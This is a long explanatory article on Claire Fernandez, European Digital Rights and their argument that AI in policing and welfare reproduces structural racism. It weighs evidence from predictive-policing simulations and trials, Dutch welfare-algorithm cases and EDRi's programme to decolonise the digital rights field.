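# Claire Fernandez and European Digital Rights on AI, structural racism and discrimination

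## Who Claire Fernandez is and what she and EDRi argue

Claire Fernandez is a human rights advocate who led European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, from November 2018 to June 2025. During those years, EDRi argued that artificial intelligence in policing, welfare and migration control reproduces racism already present in the institutions that use it, and that the law should ban some of these uses rather than try to correct them.

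Fernandez worked on minority rights before she worked on technology. According to the biography attached to her lecture abstract *Contesting power in the digital age* (2023), she worked for the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE) in Bosnia and Kosovo from 2008 to 2010, advising local authorities on good governance and minority rights. She also advised the Commissioner for Human Rights of the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body that includes the European Court of Human Rights, and revised the Commissioner's report on the human rights of Roma. From 2013 to 2018 she was deputy director of the European Network Against Racism (ENAR).

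EDRi had 44 member organisations in July 2020 and more than 50 by 2024, including Amnesty International and many groups that work in a single country. It lobbies the EU institutions on privacy, encryption, online platforms and AI. Fernandez wrote in her departure letter, *EDRi's leadership transition* (2024), that EDRi's budget almost tripled and its Brussels team doubled under her leadership. Amber Sinha, a former director of the Centre for Internet and Society in India, succeeded her in December 2025.

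Structural racism means racial disadvantage that results from the ordinary working of laws, institutions and past decisions, whether or not anyone intends it. EDRi uses the term "racialised people" for those whom a society treats as belonging to a racial group and disadvantages for that reason. A proxy is seemingly neutral data, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected trait such as ethnicity.

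Predictive policing is software that forecasts where crime will occur (place-based) or who will commit it (person-based). Amsterdam's place-based Crime Anticipation System grades parts of the city red, orange or yellow according to the burglaries, muggings and assaults it forecasts for a two-week period (Williams and Kind, *Data-driven Policing*, 2019). Risk profiling means scoring people by traits they share with others to decide whom to check, for example for benefit fraud.

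The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. It allows systems it classifies as high-risk if they meet requirements such as documentation, human oversight and risk management.

### What Fernandez has said herself

Fernandez has made only a few short statements on AI and racism under her own name, and her usual subject is power. In the Graz lecture, the closing keynote of a digital humanities conference on 14 July 2023, she warned against techno-solutionism, the belief that a technical product can solve a social problem. She argued that the expansion of computing infrastructure has given companies and states the means to control and surveil people, but the abstract does not mention race.

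In *EDRi*, Adessium Foundation's profile of the network, Fernandez comments on the difficulty of getting redress in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which an algorithm wrongly classified thousands of people as fraudsters: "it's hard to get justice when your opponent is an algorithm". In July 2024 she wrote *Meet Europe's largest digital rights network shaping EU tech policy*, a promotional article in The Parliament Magazine, where she listed equality and non-discrimination among the rights EDRi defends, and racial justice organisations among its allies.

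In her departure letter, Fernandez credits the network with exposing "the discriminatory targeting of people on the move" and the growth of police power, and she mentions the programme to decolonise the digital rights field that EDRi co-led. She also assessed the AI Act for the MacArthur Foundation, an American funder of EDRi. She said the coalition around EDRi had wanted limits on AI in policing, migration control and the public sector. It had been "partially successful", she said, with "a huge exception: law enforcement and migration control", the fields that EDRi's argument about racism mainly concerns.

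She does not explain in any of these texts how an AI system comes to disadvantage racialised people. The explanation is in documents that EDRi published while she was its director. Sarah Chander, who came to EDRi from ENAR as senior policy adviser, did much of the writing. Fernandez and Chander both sat on the advisory panel for *Data-driven Policing*, which ENAR published in 2019 and on which EDRi later relied. In EDRi's *Dear Claire* (2024), its board president also credited Fernandez's "focus on decolonising digital rights" with bringing racial justice groups into partnership. Still, the reasoning that follows is EDRi's and should not be quoted as hers.

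### The argument of July 2020

In the summer of 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, the European Commission was preparing an action plan against racism. EDRi contributed *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology* (2020), a short briefing with recommendations. Chander made the same case in brief that September in *Technology has codified structural racism* (2020), repeating some sentences almost word for word.

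EDRi's argument starts with institutions rather than software. It argues that automated decisions embed and amplify the biases of the society around them. On policing, Williams and Kind point out that police data records what people reported and where officers went, not how much crime there is in a place. By their figures, Black people in England and Wales were more than nine times as likely as white people to be stopped and searched, and each stop can add an entry to the data.

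Williams and Kind illustrate how unequal policing can affect risk scores with the Offender Group Reconviction Score, a formula that probation and prison services use to estimate the chance of reoffending. Its inputs include a person's age at first sanction (including cautions) and age at first conviction. If two boys behave alike but police stop one of them far more often, that boy is likely to receive his first caution younger, and the formula then gives him a higher risk score. Williams and Kind present this as a logical consequence and did not measure the size of the effect.

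They go further and state that minorities across Europe offend at rates similar to or lower than those of majorities. That is a sweeping claim for a whole continent, and EDRi's argument requires only that the records overstate whatever difference exists.

Removing ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables can act as proxies for it. EDRi's example is the postcode. In an invented case, two districts have 1,000 residents each, of whom 700 belong to a minority in the first district and 100 in the second. A model that uses only postcodes gives everyone in the first district a risk score of 6, because police have recorded more offences there, and everyone in the second a score of 2. Minority residents then average 5.5 and all other residents 3, even though the model has no data on ethnicity.

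People tend to believe a score once it exists. EDRi calls this automation bias, the tendency to favour what an automated system suggests, and argues that it lends "false objectivity" to old patterns of racial profiling. While still at ENAR, Chander used the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's phrase for this combination, "coded bias and imagined objectivity", in ENAR's *Data racism*. Anyone who wants to contest the result has to challenge a system without necessarily being able to see how it works. Officers are not well placed to challenge it either. Williams and Kind cite senior police who feared that their colleagues "may lack the confidence and knowledge" to override a recommendation.

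In the invented city, the 300 majority residents of the first district also have a score of 6, because the score attaches to the place and everyone who lives there gets the patrols. EDRi's explainer *Artificial Intelligence & Fundamental Rights*, from earlier in 2020, objects that such tools treat people "as individually suspicious based on inferences about a wider group". Discrimination law handles this badly, since it typically requires an individual to show worse treatment on a listed ground such as ethnicity or sex. Financial status, one of EDRi's examples, is not a listed ground, and a resident may never learn that a forecast led to the patrol. EDRi also asked the Commission to explore extending the Racial Equality Directive, the EU's main law against ethnic discrimination, to policing.

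EDRi therefore concludes that "technical adjustments in the design process" are unlikely to remove the harm, and that some uses, including predictive policing, need to be banned. For uses that fall short of the threshold for a ban, it asks for legal remedies. Its position hardened within months. In the explainer, EDRi wanted to stop AI from "solely" determining access to essential public services. In the July briefing, it dropped the word "solely" and dismissed a "human in the loop" in these fields as a superficial step.

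This argument makes empirical claims and also raises questions of law and value. An investigator with access to a system can test whether unequal policing produces unequal records and whether proxies carry ethnicity into scores. Automation bias is also an empirical matter, though its strength must vary with the office and the officer. For the step about communities, a lawyer can determine whether the law covers wealth or policing. That step also depends on whether judging a person by her neighbours wrongs her even when the forecast is accurate, which is a question of value that an audit cannot settle.

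EDRi's call for bans combines a prediction that safeguards will fail with a judgement about which risks a state may impose on people who have done nothing wrong. EDRi objects to predictive policing both because it disadvantages racialised people and because it undermines the presumption of innocence. If the first objection were the only one, a system that removed the disadvantage should be lawful, but the second objection would still apply to that system.

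### Biased officials and measurable models

In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report that EDRi commissioned, Delft University of Technology researchers Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses themselves raise the objection that police officers and caseworkers discriminated long before they had software, and that a model might do no worse than the people it advises. They acknowledge that no human process is free of bias either. They accept the comparison for now and postpone their answer to a later chapter on the economics of AI. Chander wrote the report's foreword, which includes a note that the report is not an EDRi position.

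The objection has force because bias in a model can be measured. An auditor can run the same file through a model twice, changing only the ethnicity or the postcode, and compare the scores, which nobody can do with a police officer. Williams and Kind, who criticise these tools, also suggest that oversight bodies could audit police databases for racial disparity and even check whose records officers look up.

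One reply is that only people with access to a model can measure it. When the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, its reporters had to merge several sources into their own dataset. According to Balayn and Gürses, it was unclear to the reporters whether the model predicted reoffending within two years, reoffending within ten, or the sentence a judge would have thought fitting. European police often keep their tools secret, sometimes because the vendor insists. Testing for racial disparity also requires data on race, which European countries collect to very different degrees.

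A second reply is that the comparison should be between officials who have a score and officials who don't, rather than between officials and machines, because an official is still involved. Judges and doctors follow a model's output in some cases and ignore it in others, so an unbiased score can lead to a biased decision, and a fair-minded judge or doctor can correct a skewed score.

The replies are good, but they do not establish that models discriminate more than people do. EDRi claims this in the July briefing, citing a "scale" and a "degree of opacity" beyond human processes, but offers no comparison with human decisions. The claim about scale is plausible because one model can serve a whole police force, but the claim about opacity is weaker, since an officer's hunch leaves no file at all. If anything, the objection is an argument for giving auditors a legal right of entry. It does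 not address EDRi's argument from the presumption of innocence.

### Whether engineers can remove the bias

The other answer to EDRi is to debias the system, which means changing its data or model so that its errors or results differ less between groups. The Commission favoured this approach in its Anti-Racism Action Plan of September 2020, which promised requirements for training data and procedures for "bias detection and correction". The 155-page *Beyond Debiasing* is mostly a reply to that idea.

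Engineers must first decide what "fair" means, and the possible definitions conflict. Balayn and Gürses rely on theorems that Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published in 2017. To see the conflict, suppose a tool flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people go on to reoffend; in group B, 200 do. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of those it flags do reoffend.

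| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, in total | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A person in group A who will never offend again is four times as likely as her counterpart in group B to get a flag. No cleverer algorithm escapes this, because the gap follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who do so, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, then the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged equals

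*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are equal across groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the tool makes no mistakes. Balayn and Gürses overstate this when they write that only one such measure can hold at a time, since two hold in the table and a third fails. But they are right that someone has to choose which unfairness to accept. Under a debiasing regime, the company that sells the system usually makes that choice.

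The figure *p* also relates to the first step of EDRi's argument, because nobody observes reoffending directly. The engineer has only records of arrests or convictions, so some of the difference between 500 and 200 may come from differences in policing. If a tool passes every test against those records, the tests show only that it matches the records.

But the theorem also applies to a panel of judges or a caseworker with a paper form, so by itself it gives no reason to ban software and keep the human decision-makers. It does support a demand for public decisions about which errors matter most.

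Balayn and Gürses argue more broadly that debiasing corrects a system's outputs when the harm lies in outcomes. A recruitment platform may send its online test to equal shares of disabled and non-disabled applicants and count this as fair, even though blind applicants cannot complete the test. A bank that equalises its loan approvals may lend to poor families who cannot repay. Debiasing can even make the harm worse if police use facial recognition to target a minority, because equal accuracy across skin colours lets them do it more efficiently. This example is the best support in the report for the bans EDRi wants, because the objection is to the task itself and improving the model would not remove it. But it assumes that the police are in fact targeting the minority, which has to be shown with evidence about each force.

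There are also practical difficulties. Developers often learn of a harm only after release. For example, transgender Uber drivers were locked out of the app because its facial recognition failed on them, and no bias audit had caught the problem. A model can also pass its tests in development and fail later, when the population changes or a city installs different cameras. These problems require repeated testing, and they are a stronger argument against one-off certification than against the technology.

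Balayn and Gürses would keep debiasing for the narrow applications that suit it, but they want policymakers to shift their attention to independent bias audits. They also recommend hard limits on access to sensitive data, since collecting more information about minorities to protect them can become a form of surveillance. These two requests are in tension, because an auditor who cannot learn anyone's ethnicity cannot fill in the table above. A legislator who wants both will have to decide who may hold that data and for how long.

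## What studies of police and welfare systems have found

Researchers have tested EDRi's factual claims about policing and welfare through simulations, field trials and investigations of systems already in use. Most of the careful measurement is American, and much of the European work comes from groups that campaign for bans.

### Simulated cities

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output shapes the data behind its next output. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but a police force has always sent 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. If each patrol records one offence, the records show 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. A force that allocates patrols in proportion to those records will send 60 and 40 again. The uneven split persists without getting worse, because the force doesn't learn about offences that no patrol saw.

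If the force instead moves ten patrols a year to whichever district has more records, the split becomes 70/30, then 80/20, and after four years nobody patrols the second district, even though crime has not changed. The damage depends heavily on the allocation rule, which a police chief could apply without a computer.

To look for this effect in real records, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California, through the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors of place-based predictive policing. They estimated from a national health survey that drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This disparity can arise without a feedback loop because the imbalance was already in the police records.

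To study the feedback loop, the researchers assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra offences back into it. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places and those for the rest of the city then kept growing. Because the 20% was assumed, not measured, the simulation shows that a loop can happen but not how strong it is in any real police force.

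In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled patrols in two districts using an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and a single officer goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of patrols varies randomly around the split in the starting records. If the urn starts with 60 balls for the first district and 40 for the second, the first usually ends up with between 50% and 70% of patrols. When crime differs even slightly, such as a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to the first district and 11% in the second, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

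But this assumes that police learn of crime only through patrols. Ensign and colleagues also let residents report offences. If patrol finds and residents' reports count equally, and *a* and *b* are the crime rates of the two districts, the first district's long-run share of patrols, *x*, solves

(*b* − *a*)*x*² − 2*bx* + *a* = 0.

With rates of 10% and 11%, the second district gets 53.6% of patrols, where its share of crime would justify 52.4%. That error is small compared with leaving a district without patrols. In simulations of PredPol itself, however, the forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many residents' reports.

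Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. If police go to a district 90% of the time, the analyst discards 90% of the offences that patrols discover there, which cancels the effect of the extra attention. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to about the right split. The result counts against the view that the loop can't be corrected technically, but the method relies on residents reporting crime at its true rate everywhere, and the researchers warn that it might fail otherwise.

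PredPol objected to the Oakland study on the grounds that its own software used neither arrests nor drug offences. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug offences because health surveys offered an independent measure of drug use. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not establish that the feedback loop is equally strong for burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

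Victims' reports are also biased, because victims in some districts are more likely to go to the police than in others. If the two invented districts have equal crime and residents of each make 100 reports, patrols drift from a 60/40 split back to an even one. If residents of the second district make only 50 reports, patrols settle at about 67/33. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this problem with simulated crime in Bogotá, using survey data on how often victims in each district report crimes. A model similar to PredPol's predicted only a fifth of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, and 126% of the true number in Kennedy, where 28% do.

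Correcting for each district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots more accurate, but often put them on the wrong streets. Differences in reporting also need not disadvantage minorities in the way EDRi describes. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing. A district whose residents avoid the police may also get too few patrols rather than too many.

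In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, which earlier work had not done. Hot spots policing is an older practice in which analysts map where recorded crime is densest and send patrols there. Using crime records from Baltimore, they simulated 300 days under eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

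PredPol left the smallest gap between the shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings. But patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight, and by most measures PredPol's bias grew faster than the density maps' did. Its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and mostly towards White ones when it used all crime records.

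Semsar and colleagues treat recorded crime as all crime and assume the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, so their figures are weak evidence about who deserves more patrols. The study still counts against any general claim that such software must disadvantage racialised people, because the direction of the disparity depended on which offences were included. It doesn't support using simple density maps instead, because those produced feedback loops too.

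### Field trials

Field trials can show what officers do with a map, which simulations cannot. The Los Angeles police ran one in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the day's map came from an algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, but not arrest data.

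In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared the arrests. The table gives Black and Latino people as a share of the Black, Latino and white people whom police arrested in each division, and the number of arrests inside the boxes. Treatment counts for North Hollywood are adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

| Division | Black and Latino share, analyst days | Black and Latino share, algorithm days | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days |
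|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80.4% | 80.0% | 33 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | 72.4% | 72.4% | 34 | 57 |
| Southwest | 96.1% | 97.3% | 102 | 208 |

The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and other days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained far more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in Foothill. Total arrests in each division barely changed.

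Equal proportions do not show that the existing pattern is fair. Suppose Black people commit 30% of the offences in a district but make up 60% of those arrested, because officers stop them more often. The trial would find no difference if the analyst's map and the algorithm's map both led to 60%, or if both led to 30%. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. They tested the narrower question of whether the algorithm made the pattern worse than the analysts did. This is still useful, because testing EDRi's claim that automated systems discriminate more than people do requires that comparison.

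The trial's design weakens this reassurance. The maps alternated within the same divisions, so if patrols were slowly distorting the crime records, the distortion could have affected both maps and cancelled out. There were also few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people accounted for 71 of 102 arrests in the analysts' boxes (70%) and 158 of 208 in the algorithm's (76%). That difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect too small for the trial to detect. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

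Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol. R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review, notes that several researchers who wrote the trial's original 2015 evaluation had a financial stake in the company. Random assignment limits how much these ties matter for the arrest counts, but they could still have influenced which questions the researchers asked.

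*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a working paper, studies an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 its police added two types of burglary to the offences PredPol used. Officers received new boxes, the map areas where the software predicted crime, but it kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw with similar boxes they never saw.

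Jabri found that sending patrols to a box reduced serious crime by about three incidents per thousand boxes, from an average of roughly nine, with no sign that crime moved to neighbouring areas. But arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell while arrests of Black people did not, and there was weaker evidence that police arrested more Black people over traffic incidents. These results do not contradict those of the Los Angeles trial, which compared two ways of choosing boxes rather than measuring the effect of patrolling them. Together, the studies suggest that the harm may come more from what officers do in a targeted place than from how the place was chosen.

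In a Pittsburgh trial, officers made only four arrests in some 20,000 hot spot patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the trial's forecasts used selected offences and emergency calls, and left out arrests, drug offences and data on race.

### Police systems in four European countries

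No comparable trial in Europe supports or refutes EDRi's argument. *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), published by the British charity Statewatch, is the broadest survey. It draws on work by partner organisations in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, which interviewed officials, developers and people subject to the systems, and searched contracts and evaluations. Authorities refused or ignored many of their requests for information. Statewatch campaigns on civil liberties, and all the partners concluded that governments should prohibit these systems.

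Ferris and Lyall note that most of the systems they found use conventional statistics on past offences, not artificial intelligence, a distinction often lost in the debate. Among the hot spot tools, the exceptions were PAVED and PredVol, two French machine-learning systems that the gendarmerie has since dropped. A ban limited to AI could therefore miss much of what EDRi objects to.

The survey's strongest evidence is about the data the systems use. PAVED's 15 social variables included nationality, immigration and household income. A Spanish police system divided Madrid's residents into nationality groups and set a target amount of patrol time for each. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System originally counted residents with a "non-Western" background. Its developers later removed that count but kept data on income and benefits, which can act as proxies for background. The problem with such inputs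 is clear without an audit, but their presence alone is not enough to tell how much they changed where police went.

Ferris and Lyall also show how a forecast can give police legal powers. In Berlin, police may check identities without concrete suspicion in places they classify as affected by crime. In France, a source told the campaign group La Quadrature du Net that officers used PAVED's hot spots to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity and vehicle checks. This matters for EDRi's point about collective suspicion because people can lose a protection just by being in a particular place.

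There is less evidence on whether police then single out racialised people. For Berlin, Ferris and Lyall rely on a legal scholar, a residents' initiative and video interviews with Black men who describe repeated checks in Görlitzer Park. The testimony is credible and consistent, but it does not show whether the designation changed how officers behaved there. That would require records of checks by ethnicity, inside and outside the zone, from before and after the designation. Belgian police have historically not had to record their stops.

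Some of the person-based tools were bad. VeriPol, a Spanish system, scanned crime reports for signs of lying. It learned from reports that an officer had labelled true or false, including unresolved cases, so it could at best imitate that officer. Spain's interior ministry said the police stopped using it because it lacked validity in court proceedings.

### Dutch welfare systems

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested documents on welfare risk profiling in five European countries. According to the Pulitzer Center, which supports investigative journalism, the newsroom found algorithms that processed data on claimants' mental health, language fluency and clothing. The best-documented cases are from the Netherlands.

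From 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a self-learning model, and officials examined the applications with the highest risk scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials could reclaim an entire year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. They also targeted groups of parents through their childminding agencies, which did not require the model. The summary that an algorithm classified thousands of people as fraudsters leaves out the officials' role. An early official estimate was that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the state has since recognised more than 30,000 as victims.

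In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts that December, and the government resigned in January 2021. The regulator's finding is the firmest official support for EDRi's position, but it concerns a trait that the model used directly, not a proxy. It also does not establish how many parents would have escaped investigation if the model had not used nationality.

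SyRI was a Dutch system that linked files from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. EDRi's July 2020 briefing incorrectly dates the judgment to 2019.

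The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It noted that the state had used the system only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and saw a risk that it would make unintended links based on poverty or migration background. Because the state would not disclose the risk model, the judges could not check whether that risk had been dealt with. They also could not establish exactly what kind of software SyRI was. The case is good evidence for EDRi's complaint that people cannot contest a system they cannot see, but only indirect evidence about racial discrimination.

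Amsterdam then tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It used 15 characteristics and no data on nationality or gender. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* described the result in June 2025. The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap largely disappeared in tests.

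In the 2023 pilot, on about 1,600 real applications, a gap returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model was also little better than caseworkers at finding the right files, and the city abandoned it. Balayn and Gürses had warned of a similar failure, in which a model passes its tests and is then used on a different population. That Amsterdam gave up despite having money, outside advice and good intentions should lower confidence that a procurement rule will do better, although one short pilot cannot prove that debiasing never works.

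### Amnesty's review of risk profiling

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further than any of these cases. Amnesty, a campaign group, surveyed academic literature from several disciplines, spoke to experts and drew on a decade of its own investigations, then assessed the findings under human rights law. It did not audit a new system. Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people or groups are to break a rule, and objects to it whether it uses simple scoring rules or machine learning.

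Amnesty International argues that governments train risk-profiling systems on administrative records collected for other purposes. It adds that developers can predict only recorded events, such as a new arrest, not the "risk" itself. More data from the same offices does not help. Amnesty concludes that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory and asks states to prohibit it in law enforcement, migration and social security.

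The point about measurement is sound, and the Oakland study illustrates it well. The word "inherently" is harder to defend on the evidence. Documented failures cannot show how often such systems fail, because investigators look where they suspect harm. The disparities also do not always fall on racialised people. When PredPol's method used all crime records in Baltimore, it shifted mostly towards White neighbourhoods, and Amsterdam's pilot wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often.

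Amnesty, like EDRi, objects to suspecting people because they resemble others. By that standard, both versions of the Amsterdam model would be unacceptable, whatever their error rates.

Amnesty also says there is remarkably little published evidence that risk profiling works. The Dutch experience with welfare fits that claim, but it is too strong for place-based policing. Trials in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh and Jabri's study all reported less crime where patrols followed forecasts, although a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction.

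## EDRi's programme to decolonise digital rights

While criticising police forces and welfare offices, EDRi also concluded that unequal power shaped the organisations that defend digital rights. In 2020, EDRi and the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), which pays for digital rights lawsuits in Europe, began a formal programme to "decolonise" the field. They used the word to mean changing who holds power in digital rights work and how the field treats harms rooted in colonial history.

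### How campaigners saw discrimination in 2017 and 2018

*Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019) gives some idea of how European campaigners thought before the programme. For the study, Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed 30 people from 28 civil society organisations between August 2017 and March 2018. Some organisations worked on poverty, a particular minority or human rights in general, and others on digital and consumer rights. In four pilot interviews, nobody understood or identified with the term "algorithmic discrimination", so the researchers asked about technology, data and discrimination first and raised automated systems afterwards.

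People who worked on poverty or with minorities talked about police violence against Roma, or about migrants in Poland who could not enrol a child in kindergarten online without a national identity number. Some of these stories involved technology, but the interviewees did not see it as the cause. One described a police register of Roma in Sweden, but even that involved no sophisticated automation.

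Digital and consumer rights groups mostly spoke about mass surveillance and breaches of data protection law, which they treated as harming everyone equally. One interviewee's group did not feel it had "a mandate to speak out against racism". The interviewee explained that privacy and free speech can win support across parties, whereas work on discrimination belongs to one side of politics.

Groups that fought racism or poverty neglected digital rights in turn. They tended to see biased algorithms as a remote problem compared with violence and exclusion. The two sides' aims could also conflict, as when some anti-racism campaigners wanted governments to collect more data on ethnicity to prove inequality, while digital rights groups distrusted such collection. Balayn and Gürses's recommendations on bias audits contain the same conflict.

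Gangadharan and Niklas chose their sample for variety rather than at random, and it included no groups from southern Europe, so the study cannot show how common each view was. The interviews ended just as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the political use of Facebook data was breaking. But the study supports the complaint that digital rights groups lacked a vocabulary for racism. Few interviewees on either side talked about exclusion from political decisions, which became the main concern of the decolonising programme.

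### Why hiring for diversity was not enough

DFF's founder and then director, Nani Jansen Reventlow, gave her reasons in an October 2020 speech, *Decolonising Digital Rights*. One of her examples was the contact-tracing apps that many governments introduced during the pandemic. Digital rights groups asked whether these apps protected personal data, but paid less attention to people without a recent smartphone, whom even a perfectly private app could not warn.

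She said the people working in digital rights clearly did not reflect European society, but she gave no figures for them, and her employment statistics came from Silicon Valley companies. In *Decolonising the Field, Decolonising Ourselves* (2021), Jansen Reventlow pointed to the group photograph from DFF's 2018 strategy meeting and wrote that DFF was "probably not" equipped to support the field it wanted. Her account is credible as an insider's judgement, but it does not measure the problem.

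Jansen Reventlow called "diversity and inclusion" a euphemism because it treats the problem as a shortage of candidates. A privacy group might hire a Roma lawyer but leave its priorities, board and funders' conditions unchanged, so she would work on an agenda that other people had set. Laurence Meyer, who led DFF's work on racial and social justice, ran the programme with EDRi's Sarah Chander. In *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (2021), they reported that participants at a DFF meeting in early 2021 observed that for many communities the first digital rights issue is getting a device, or the electricity to run it.

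The word "decolonising" is harder to defend than the complaint about power. DFF's page explaining the term, *Decolonising Digital Rights*, traces racism, sexism, ableism, homophobia and transphobia to a history of domination and colonisation. This link is easy to see for racism against people from former colonies but much less so for discrimination against disabled people, and DFF offers no argument for it. Meyer and Chander also reported that participants struggled to say what a decolonised field would look like, and Jansen Reventlow feared that the term would become a buzzword.

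Meyer and Chander list Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's well-known 2012 essay *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* among their influences. Tuck and Yang argue that decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous peoples, and that people who use the word for social justice in general empty it of that meaning. A programme about grants and working practices in Europe is open to this objection, even though its organisers also call for material reparations.

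### Two years of design

Meyer and Chander date the joint work to 2019, while DFF dates the formal start to 2020. That year DFF spoke to more than 30 people and organisations usually absent from European digital rights meetings, and an online gathering followed in December.

The design phase began on 17 and 18 June 2021. According to Meyer's *Decolonising Phase II* (2021), it brought together about 30 participants from roughly 24 organisations. DFF's *Participants in the Decolonising Process* lists staff of digital rights groups such as Bits of Freedom and the SHARE Foundation, and of ENAR, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants. Staff of foundations that fund such groups, including Open Society Foundations and Luminate, also took part. Five working groups dealt with funding, organisations, partnerships, public engagement and the content of the programme.

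By October 2021, many participants felt that the organisers had rushed them into writing a "theory of change", a plan of how activities lead to a goal, and some found the whole task too big, as Meyer and Chander admitted in *Decolonising Digital Rights* (2021). Others warned that people would drop out if the group spent too long discussing its own methods. The organisers interviewed every participant and moved the end of the design phase from June to December 2022. In *Take it personal, and don't* (2022), Meyer and Chander describe what they added, including lessons on anti-colonial theory and a first in-person meeting, in Italy.

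The last meeting took place in Essaouira, Morocco, in December 2022. Europeans in the group needed no visa or could request one online. Participants with African citizenship faced a long application wherever they lived, and some missed the meeting because they never received an answer. EDRi and DFF's *Decolonising Digital Rights* (2023) also describes a confrontation at a restaurant decorated with sculptures of Black people in servile poses, during which staff and the owner made racist and transphobic remarks. The organisers had planned to put the programme together on the final day, but used the time for the group's response to the incident instead.

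Meyer and Chander report these difficulties frankly. But they also ran the process, so their accounts can't replace independent criticism from participants.

### What the outline proposes

In April 2023 EDRi and DFF invited comments on Meyer and Chander's draft, *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe* (2023). It defines decolonising as healing and reparations, imagining alternatives to the present order, and redistributing resources. Its proposals are more practical than this definition suggests.

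The programme's main proposal is an annual Digital Anti-Colonial Summer School, where racial, social and economic justice groups would set the agenda for digital rights work. They would publish the agenda as a manifesto for funders, policymakers and campaigners. An online platform would list funding, events and possible partners for groups outside the field.

Several proposals concern funding. Funders, grantees and community experts would meet in a "Learning and Design Lab" to redesign how foundations take applications, choose who decides on them and end grants. Participating funders would publish guidelines on paying for activists' childcare, healthcare and income support. Researchers would investigate the colonial roots of the foundations that fund digital rights in Europe and recommend how these foundations could make reparations.

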